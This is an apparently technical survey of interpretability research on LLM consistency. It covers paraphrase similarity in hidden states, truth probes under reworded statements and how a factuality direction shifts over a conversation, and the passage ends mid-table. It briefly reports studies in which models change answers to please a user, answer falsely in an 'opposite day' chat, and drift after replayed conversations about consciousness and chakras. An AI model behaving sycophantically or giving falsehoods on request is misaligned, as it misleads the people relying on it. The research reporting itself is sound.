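*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) covers five larger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each gave a yes-or-no verdict on ten moral scenarios in two wordings, once with thinking and once without. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings on 9 or 10 of the 10 scenarios. Across the five models, 48 of 50 pairs matched without thinking and 46 of 50 with it, too small a difference to show that thinking had an effect.

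Yes-or-no verdicts also match by chance more often than the answers in the Maryland study, and ten pairs is a very small sample. A score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the test cannot distinguish a model that changes one verdict in fifty from one that changes one in three.

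## Where paraphrases lie in a model's hidden states

A model can reach the same answer to two wordings through different computations, so matching answers leave open whether it treated the wordings alike. Researchers can check by comparing the hidden states that the two wordings produce. This takes five steps:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Choose a token position. Two wordings rarely have the same number of tokens, so their hidden states don't line up one to one. Most researchers take the last token, which can draw on everything before it, or average over all tokens, which they call mean pooling.
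3. Run the model on each wording and record one vector, or list of numbers, for each.
4. Compute how similar the two vectors are.
5. Compute the same score for unrelated pairs and for near-identical sentences with different meanings.

The usual score is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

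### Why raw cosine misleads

The hidden states at a given layer often point in roughly the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by averaging the hidden states for each token in the vocabulary. At the last layer, the center of these averages was 379 units from the origin, and a typical average was only about 0.3 times that distance from the center.

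An invented example with three numbers per hidden state shows the effect on cosine. Suppose a question has the hidden state (50, 5, 0), its paraphrase has (50, 4, 3), and an unrelated question has (50, 0, 5). The mean hidden state over a large collection of sentences is (50, 0, 0).

| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Question and paraphrase | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Question and unrelated question | 0.990 | 0.00 |

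Before the correction, a score of 0.99 doesn't show that two paraphrases agree, because unrelated questions score that high too. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) made the same point with a hypothetical case in which random pairs average 0.99, so a score of 0.95 means that two vectors are unusually different. It subtracted the random-pair average from the score. A different correction is to subtract the mean vector before computing the cosine. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this lowered the average cosine between clusters of hidden states in Pythia-160m, a small research model, from 0.362 to 0.002.

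Mean pooling adds another problem, which Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive from a simple model. They treat each token's hidden state as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging over many tokens keeps the shared vector and cancels much of the noise, so long texts look more alike than short ones. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

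1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ measures how strong the noise is relative to the shared vector. Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors with a ρ of about 41. At that value the formula gives 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, although neither pair has any content in common.

Length also mattered in a real model, Mistral-7B. The ratio of the two lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. Mitra and Kumar recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares two whole sets of vectors and showed almost no dependence on length. But CKA averaged 0.9997 on these translations, so there was hardly any variation for length to explain.

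Subtracting the mean removes the vector that all texts share. Two paraphrases also share whatever represents their common meaning, and that too stands out more when averaged over more tokens. The comparison pairs should therefore be about as long as the paraphrases.

### Shared meaning or shared words

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested every layer of several models with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the order of the three distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time.

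Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 confused distractors with paraphrases in all layers, though less often in later ones. Averaging over tokens generally worked better than using the last token. Rizwan and colleagues also tested embedding models, which are trained specifically to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. These were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did poorly when only a color, a size or the relation between two things had changed.

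This test is deliberately hard because the distractor shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured the effect of word overlap on embeddings. In naturally written examples, a reversal of meaning may only add "not", while a faithful restatement uses mostly new words. Reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and restatements about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. When word overlap was equal, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The failures that Rizwan and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that shared words pull hidden states together, but not that meaning has little effect.

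Comparing separately computed vectors can also underestimate what a model can recognize. "Flights from Rome to Oslo" and "flights from Oslo to Rome" contain the same words but mean different things. For such pairs, *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) found that a probe could detect whether the meanings matched better when the model read both sentences together than when it read them separately. In Llama 3 and Mistral, the probe on the joint reading scored 0.90, while the models' stated answers scored 0.61.

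### Separating wording from meaning

Cosine similarity reduces the difference between two hidden states to one number. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) instead looked for directions along which a hidden state changes when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

They built 1,400 groups of 41 sentences each. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?" and contains:

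- 20 paraphrases, such as "Which language holds official status in France?"
- 10 small changes of meaning, such as "What is the national currency of France?"
- 10 large changes of meaning, such as "What is the longest river in South America?"

For each group, they recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer of nine open models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They subtracted the original question's hidden state from that of each variant, which shows how far and in which direction each change moved it. They then scored each direction v by the ratio

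λ(v) = (average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v when only the wording changes)

Suppose paraphrases move the hidden state by an average squared distance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, while changes of meaning move it by 4 and 9. The ratios of meaning to paraphrase movement are 1 and 9, so the second direction responds mainly to meaning. A standard matrix calculation, the generalized eigenvalue problem, finds the directions with the highest ratios. Dasgupta and colleagues usually kept 32 of them. They call the part of the hidden state along these directions the invariant part and the rest the nuisance part.

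The researchers used half of each group to find the directions and the other half to test them. That left ten paraphrases and ten changed questions to find directions in hidden states that, in most of these models, have 4,096 numbers. Ten paraphrases show no movement in most directions, so the researchers added a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio finite. Ten changed questions can produce at most ten directions with a ratio above zero, so at least 22 of the 32 directions contain no information about changes of meaning. This probably did little harm, since the main results were almost the same with 1, 10 or 32 directions.

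The invariant part was clearest in the middle and later layers. The layer-by-layer ratios come from a single example in Llama, where the highest ratios generally rose with depth. Experiments that changed the hidden states directly provide stronger evidence because they covered all nine models and all 1,400 groups.

In these experiments, the researchers replaced one part of the original question's hidden state with the same part from another sentence, the donor, and let the model continue. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. For scale, a shift from 75–25 to 50–50 between two tokens has a KL divergence of 0.13 (with natural logarithms). The ranges below run across the nine models:

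| Part replaced | Donor | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| Invariant | Changed meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 |
| Invariant | Different group | 0.974–0.991 |
| Nuisance | Paraphrase | 0.118–0.149 |
| Nuisance | Changed meaning, same group | 0.109–0.138 |
| Nuisance | Different group | 0.014–0.105 |

Replacing the invariant part had 8 to 10 times as much effect on the output when the replacement came from a text with a different meaning as when it came from a paraphrase. Dasgupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the invariant part causally affects the output according to meaning. The invariant part clearly affects the output, but some of the contrast comes from how the method selects directions. It picks those in which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping in the invariant part of a paraphrase changes the hidden state very little. Comparing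 swaps that change the hidden state by equal amounts would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of a larger change.

Taking the nuisance part from a paraphrase changed the output about three times as much as taking the invariant part did. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance part probably still contains some meaning. Strangely, nuisance parts from other groups changed the output less than those from paraphrases, but these figures cover only three groups. So the models have directions that respond mostly to meaning, but differences in wording still reach the output through the rest of the hidden state.

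### Patterns of distance between questions

A model may place paraphrases far from their originals but keep the distances among the questions the same. Suppose three questions lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and polite versions of them lie at 10, 11 and 13. Each question is 10 units from its own paraphrase and at most 3 from the other originals, so the model would fail a pairwise test. But the polite wording shifts every question by the same amount, so the distances among the polite versions are 1, 2 and 3, the same as among the originals.

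To detect this, researchers record the distances between all pairs of items in a distance matrix, or their similarities in a similarity matrix. They build one matrix from the original wordings and another from the paraphrases, then correlate the two. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to compare different models. The correlation was 0.47 when both models read the same sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the original words in scrambled order. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did, which suggests that early layers mostly reflect which words are present.

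Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a similar progression in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. Using about 2,000 short sentences, they checked whether nearest neighbors among the originals were also close together among the paraphrases. Their score is 1 if the nearest neighbors are the same and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. The score was low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

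But sentences with the same grammar and unrelated meanings also scored high, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush." When the researchers joined the hidden states of the last six tokens instead of averaging them, pairs like this scored above 0.7 at every layer. A high score can therefore come from sentence structure rather than shared meaning.

Acevedo and colleagues then tested for meaning more directly. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's translations into six languages and removed the component along that average from the original sentence's hidden state. The correct paraphrase had been among the three closest sentences 85% of the time at the best layer, and the removal lowered this to 66%. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence lowered it only to 83%. Part of the similarity between paraphrases therefore comes from something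 that translations share, most likely meaning.

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, introduced a score called Shesha, which measures whether the pattern of distances is reliable in the first place. Its standard version works on a single set of hidden states:

1. Randomly divide the numbers in each vector into two halves.
2. Build one distance matrix from the first halves and another from the second halves.
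3. Compute the rank correlation between the two matrices, which depends on the order of the distances and not their size.
4. Repeat with about 30 random divisions and average the results.

In a stable representation, if one half of the numbers places the question about France's language closer to the one about its currency than to the one about rivers, the other half will too. Another version is meant to divide the items instead of the numbers. Two separate sets of items have no pairs in common to compare, so that version needs reference items that appear in both.

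A high score on the standard version of Shesha indicates that the pattern of distances is spread across the whole vector. It does not show that a model is consistent across paraphrases, since the standard version involves no rewording. The score is useful to check before comparing the patterns for two wordings, because a pattern that differs between two halves of the same vector is unlikely to stay the same after a paraphrase.

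Shesha and CKA are moderately correlated (+0.47) for representations as models actually produce them. Raju reports that the two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01 across 2,463 sets of representations, but this average is misleading because many of the sets were artificially altered versions of others. For compressed versions, the correlation was −0.47.

The most relevant test for language models compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Shesha measured an average change of 25.1%, and CKA measured 12.8%. The two scores have different scales, so the larger number does not show that Shesha is more accurate. In a separate test, Raju gradually added noise to 26 sentence-embedding models. Shesha exceeded a 5% change before CKA in 19 of them, with the same rate of false alarms, but the two predicted the loss of accuracy about equally well.

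### Instruction tuning in 2024

Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of requests and good responses. These examples express similar requests in many ways, so they might also teach the model to treat paraphrases alike. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and ten versions of it tuned on different datasets. They took the last token's hidden state at the final layer and subtracted the average cosine of non-paraphrases from that of paraphrases. A larger gap means that the model separates the two more clearly. The table shows the base model and four of the ten tuned ones, along with how often each gave the same answer to two wordings of a ParaRel fact:

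| Model | Gap on MRPC | Gap on TaPaCo | Gap on ParaRel | Same answer on ParaRel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 0.010 | 0.140 | 0.474 | 81.9 |
| sni-7b | 0.045 | 0.308 | 0.629 | 84.1 |
| cot-7b | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.615 | 81.9 |
| oasst1-7b | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.553 | 80.5 |
| sharegpt-7b | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.513 | 83.8 |

All ten tuned models had a larger gap than the base model on MRPC and ParaRel, and eight of the ten did on TaPaCo. But only six of the ten beat the base model's answer consistency on ParaRel by more than the 1.4 points that Fierro and colleagues treat as noise. Across the tuned models, the correlation between the ParaRel gap and answer consistency is only about 0.1. Ten models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results don't support using the gap to predict which model will answer more consistently.

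The columns also show how much the choice of non-paraphrases matters. For ParaRel and TaPaCo they were random pairs, while those from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs, resembled each other but differed in meaning. The base model's gap was 0.474 on ParaRel and 0.010 on MRPC. The datasets differ in other ways too, but much of ParaRel's larger gap probably comes from topic, since two random facts are rarely about the same thing.

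Training for consistent answers can also bring the hidden states of paraphrases closer together. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models to give the same answer to different versions of a prompt. This raised the average cosine similarity between the versions' final-layer hidden states by 0.040, with increases on 10 of 11 datasets. On the tasks checked, the hidden states for different correct labels stayed apart, so the training had not simply made all hidden states similar.

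### Similar hidden states, different answers

Two paraphrases can have a very high corrected cosine and still get different answers. Suppose their hidden states are (50, 5, 0.1) and (50, 5, −0.1), and the model answers "yes" only when the third number is positive. After subtracting the mean hidden state, (50, 0, 0), the cosine is 0.999, but the answers are opposite. Even a small difference between hidden states can change the answer if it lies in a direction that affects the answer.

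Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, express this as an approximate upper limit, valid for small differences:

change in log probability of an answer ≤ (gradient length) × (distance between hidden states)

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. When the gradient is steep, a small difference between hidden states can have a large effect on the log probability, although the actual effect can be far below the limit the gradient implies.

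In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between versions of a prompt grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. This seems to contradict what Acevedo and colleagues found in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, but the two studies used different measures. Hidden states can become longer with depth, as they do in GPT-2, so two of them can move apart in absolute distance while getting closer relative to other sentences. Liu and Chu also set the difference between versions to zero at a chosen layer, which made the outputs less sensitive to wording. This confirms that the difference affects the outputs, but almost any difference that reaches the output would pass this test.

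Conversely, in a case from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), replacing "Answer" with "ANSWER" did not affect a model's correct choice of D but greatly changed how parts of the prompt combined to produce it.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) followed five wordings of a counting task through Llama-3.2-3B. The correct answer was 10. Applying the model's output step to the hidden state just before layer 26 shows which number it favored at that point:

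| Wording | Number favored before layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

With both the original and the "how many" wording, the model favored the correct number before layer 26, but it gave that number as its answer for only one of them. The two hidden states must have differed in something other than the favored number, and the remaining layers turned that difference into different answers.

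## Whether true and false statements stay separable when reworded

The distance between two hidden states is a poor measure of what information they contain. Two wordings of a statement can produce very different hidden states that both encode that it is true, and detecting this requires a probe. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones in their usual wording but not after a rewording that preserves their meaning, the model's knowledge may depend on the wording.

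*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's research lab FAIR and the University of Zurich, examines why trivial edits to a prompt often change a model's answer. The model might know a fact but fail to apply it in an unusual prompt, or the knowledge itself might be fragile. If the knowledge is fragile, the model's hidden states would also stop separating true statements from false ones when the statements are reworded.

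### Earlier claims of a truth direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds the results. If the total is high for true statements and low for false ones, researchers call the list of weights a truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that large models have a truth direction that works across topics. They computed it by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones.

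In Meta's LLaMA-2, a probe built only from number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified 97% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier trained on only the words and letter sequences of the same comparisons scored 49% on the Spanish statements, no better than chance.

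*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) showed one way such a direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, tracking truth helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer toy model trained on text with this pattern learned to separate true statements from false ones.

Negation caused the most trouble for these probes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* found that two earlier methods, one of which trains a probe without truth labels, failed to generalize in very basic ways. A probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified only 37% of the negated versions correctly in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. It may have learned how closely the city and the country are associated, and a close association means that the original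 statement is true but the negated version is false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models have two directions related to truth. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other has its true and false sides swapped when they do. A classifier based on this finding classified 94% of simple statements correctly.

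### How the 2025 study measured separability

Haller and colleagues used four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (school science) and MMLU (exam questions from many fields) consist of questions, so the researchers paired each question with one of its answer options, either correct or incorrect.

They then altered the texts in five ways:

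- **Typos:** one to five random character changes.
- **Punctuation:** a stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- **Word order:** rearranged clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- **Negation:** a negated version of the sentence, with its truth label reversed.
- **Translation:** a machine translation into French or Spanish.

Few of these resemble an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues explain that it is hard to automatically generate unusual paraphrases that keep the meaning.

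Three readouts gave each text a truth score. The first was a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token. The second was a non-linear probe, a small neural network that read the same hidden state. The third, called P(True), used the model's own output. The model saw six worked examples and then had to label a new statement as (A) correct or (B) incorrect. If it gives the two letters probabilities p(A) and p(B), then

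P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

For instance, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a P(True) of 0.75. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each readout ranked true statements above false ones.

The researchers trained new probes for every altered version of a dataset and tested them on held-out statements from that version. They trained more than 2,000 probes in total on ten open models from the Llama 3, Gemma-3 and OLMo families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All ten are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026.

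### Perplexity and the robustness slope

Haller and colleagues suspected that the hidden states separate true from false only when a text resembles the training data. For most models that data is secret, so they used perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar a text is. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If a typo lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises to 13.4.

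The OLMo models' training data is public, which allowed a direct check of whether perplexity tracks how rare a text is. Across versions of the True-False dataset, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the text's six-token sequences appeared in that data, so rarer text did tend to have higher perplexity. But a typo makes text both rarer and harder to read, and neither perplexity nor sequence counts can separate the two effects.

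Unfamiliar content can also raise perplexity, even when the wording is ordinary. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied made-up statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They left the hidden states of 16 models unchanged and retrained a truth probe with the made-up statements labeled as true. This reversed up to 40% of the probe's classifications, compared with at most 8.2% when they did the same with well-known fiction. Unfamiliar content can therefore make a probe unstable without any rewording.

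Haller and colleagues measured robustness by plotting AUROC against average perplexity for all versions of a dataset and fitting a straight line. A steep downward slope means that separability falls quickly as perplexity rises. They call the slopes standardized, but some reach −5.30, and a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, which cannot go below −1. The slopes also do not measure how many points of AUROC a model lost.

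This makes it risky to compare slopes across models, because each model has its own perplexities. Suppose two models both fall from an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.76, but perplexity rises by 10 in the first and by 40 in the second. The first model's slope is four times as steep, even though both models' AUROC fell by the same amount.

### The decline and where it was steepest

On the original True-False statements, all three readouts had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell as perplexity rose, with these slopes:

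| Readout | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

On True-False, P(True) declined more steeply than the probes, but given the standard errors, the difference could be chance. The slopes used here come from the paper's tables, because its text swaps the two probes' slopes on True-False.

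With the non-linear probe, all ten models had negative slopes on True-False. Gemma-3 4B had the flattest, at −0.07, and its slopes on the other three datasets were also close to zero. A flat slope can mean that a probe stayed accurate, but also that it had little accuracy to lose. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes, since its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements. The slopes of the larger ones on True-False were:

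| Model | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |

By the non-linear probe, the largest model was the least robust. By P(True), it was the most robust.

The researchers also checked whether knowledge is more robust when the model can use it, by looking at only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the standard benchmark. AUROC was higher on these questions but fell at least as steeply, with a non-linear slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. So a correct answer to the usual wording does not indicate that the hidden states will separate true from false when the wording changes.

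The slope of −0.53 is also far from the −1.76 in the first table, although both describe the same model and probe on MMLU. The first table covers 11 topics, while the later test covers all MMLU topics. Three of the 11 are history topics with very long texts, and longer texts seem to have much steeper slopes. The five MMLU topics with the longest texts have the five steepest slopes, from −1.42 to −2.25. A few typos barely change the average perplexity of a long text, so even a modest loss of AUROC gives a steep slope. These slopes therefore don't show that the model knows history less robustly than sociology.

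The effect on AUROC also depended on the type of alteration. Typos, stray punctuation and changed word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, even though perplexity hardly changed, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity cannot explain that drop. Negation had almost no effect on either probe but lowered the AUROC of P(True).

### Training a new probe or reusing an old one

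Most earlier studies tested whether a probe trained on one set of statements worked on another. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version of the statements, which tests whether true and false statements are still separable within that version.

A probe can fail on reworded statements even when true and false ones are still separable, because rewording may change the direction that separates them. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. In the original wording, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). After rewording, they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the original wording uses only the first number, which is now always 0, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. A new probe trained on the reworded statements uses the second number and gets an AUROC of 1. If rewording had moved every statement to (0, 0), both probes would have an AUROC of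 0.5.

If a probe trained on one wording also separates true from false statements in another, the direction it uses is invariant to that rewording. If it fails, the information may have disappeared or moved to another direction. Training a new probe on the reworded statements helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe succeeds, the information is present, though possibly along another direction. If it also fails, that is better evidence that the information was lost, but only at the layer and token tested.

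Whether a probe transfers across wordings still matters for the model's behavior, because the weights of the model's later layers stay the same for every wording. If those layers read truth along one direction, they may be unable to use information that rewording moves to another direction, even though a new probe can find it.

Probes trained on the original statements often fail on negated ones, but when Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, these separated true from false about as well as probes had on the originals. The failures in earlier studies therefore came from probes not transferring to negated statements.

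Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same for other kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on factual, logical or fictional statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when the model changed its answer to please a user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so a general direction existed that the more narrowly trained probes had missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise describes a truth probe that failed although a linear probe could still recover the truth from the hidden states.

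Tests with wordings closer to ordinary paraphrases give mixed results. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions. But the rephrasing only added openings such as "Simply put" to otherwise unchanged answers.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers. She then trained a probe to tell the two versions apart, rather than to separate true statements from false ones. When she reworded the questions, the probe's AUROC fell to near chance. This shows that the difference between the versions is tied to the wording of the questions, but a model's ordinary knowledge of facts may not be.

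### Other explanations for the decline

Haller and colleagues found that these probes work less well on altered text. They conclude that models learn shallow knowledge that depends on superficial resemblance to their training data, but several other explanations could account for part of the decline.

**Damaged input.** Some alterations remove information that any reader would need. One changed letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but keeps the label "true". Garg showed how much this can matter with a small model trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data became noisier, a probe's R² (the share of variation it could predict) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a worse internal representation. But the best R² that anyone could have achieved from the same data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg therefore computes

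share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was using the available information as well as before.

For altered statements, the ceiling would be the score of a careful reader who knows the facts. That ceiling should stay near 1 after a single typo, so a large drop in a model's score would be good evidence of brittle knowledge in that case. The ceiling could be much lower with a stray symbol every five characters. A single slope mixes mild and severe alterations.

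A fluent mistranslation can have low perplexity and still change whether a statement is true. Such errors would produce the pattern Haller and colleagues found, in which AUROC fell a lot and perplexity hardly changed. A model that knows fewer facts in French and Spanish than in English would produce the same pattern. Bilingual readers could distinguish the two explanations by checking a sample of the translations.

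A shortage of training data for the probes does not seem to be the main reason AUROC fell. Noisy text may require more training examples, but a shortage should hurt a larger probe more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe has about 4,100 parameters and the non-linear one about 1.1 million, yet their slopes were very similar on all four datasets. A direct test would be to train the probes on more altered statements and see whether AUROC recovers.

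The probes read only the last token, which some alterations change. Marks and Tegmark usually read the hidden state at the final period. When they read it at the last word instead, the hidden states sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" were close together whether true or false. Rearranging a sentence puts a different word at the end, and with stray punctuation, information that normally collects at the final period may spread over many symbols.

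Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for the original statements and used it for all the altered versions, but the best layer can depend on the statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but in the middle layers they ranked them well. True and false arithmetic statements became separable only in later layers. If typos also delay the layer at which a model represents a statement's meaning, using a fixed layer will make the loss of separability look larger than it is.

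The choice of layers is a particular problem for the 70B model, which has 80 layers. The study tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last, so it skipped more than 40 layers in a row. Ying and colleagues compared layers throughout a later model of the same size and chose layer 33, one of those skipped here.

The P(True) results also suggest that the probes missed some information in this model. On the same True-False statements, P(True)'s slope was about a quarter as steep as the non-linear probe's. The model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so the information must have been available at some layer or token when it answered. However, the P(True) prompt includes examples and an instruction to judge the statement, while the probes read the bare statement. Poulis and colleagues found that such instructions change truth directions and can help probes generalize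 on factual statements. The model may therefore compute whether an altered statement is true only when it is prompted to judge it.

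## How the internal representation of a question changes during a conversation

A model's hidden states for a question depend on the conversation before it, even when the question's wording stays the same. A probe trained on isolated questions may therefore fail partway through a conversation, much as a probe can fail on reworded statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Within a few turns, their probe could classify answers as false that it had previously classified as true, and vice versa.

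### The factuality direction and the margin score

The researchers fitted a "factuality" direction in four steps:

1. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This balance keeps a probe from succeeding by simply favoring "yes" or "no".
2. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if Gemma had already given that answer.
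3. They recorded the hidden state at the answer token.
4. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that turns its total into a probability, to predict whether the answer was correct. They held back 10% of the questions for testing.

Because the researchers supply both answers, they can see how the model represents an answer it would never give itself.

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's total for answer a to question q, before it becomes a probability. If a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one, then

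margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over the questions. A positive margin means that correct answers lie further toward the "factual" side than incorrect ones. A negative margin means that the incorrect answers do. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out.

An invented example with two questions shows how the score works. The correct answer to both is "no" if, like the study, we treat it as a fact that a language model has no qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

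| Question | Moment | φ for "no" | φ for "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Start | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | Start | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | After a chat about consciousness | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | After a chat about consciousness | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The margin falls from 8 to 1.5 but stays positive, although the second question has completely inverted. Lampinen and colleagues therefore computed separate margins for generic questions and for questions on the conversation's topic.

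### Opposite day

In the first experiment's short scripted chat, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then answers two example questions incorrectly, agreeing for instance that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this chat, the probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers to science questions it had not seen in training. The announcement weakened the separation, and the examples reversed it. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed.

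Gemma mostly complied, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is nearly always the true one in an ordinary chat.

To separate truth from expected behavior, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day chat, labeling each answer by whether it was actually true. This required a direction that tracked truth even when the user asked for falsehoods. But the training included only one way of asking for falsehoods, so in other situations the probe could still track expected behavior instead of truth.

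### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

With the new probe, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. The margin for questions on the topic became negative in both. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows:

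| Questions | No conversation (%) | After consciousness (%) | After chakras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

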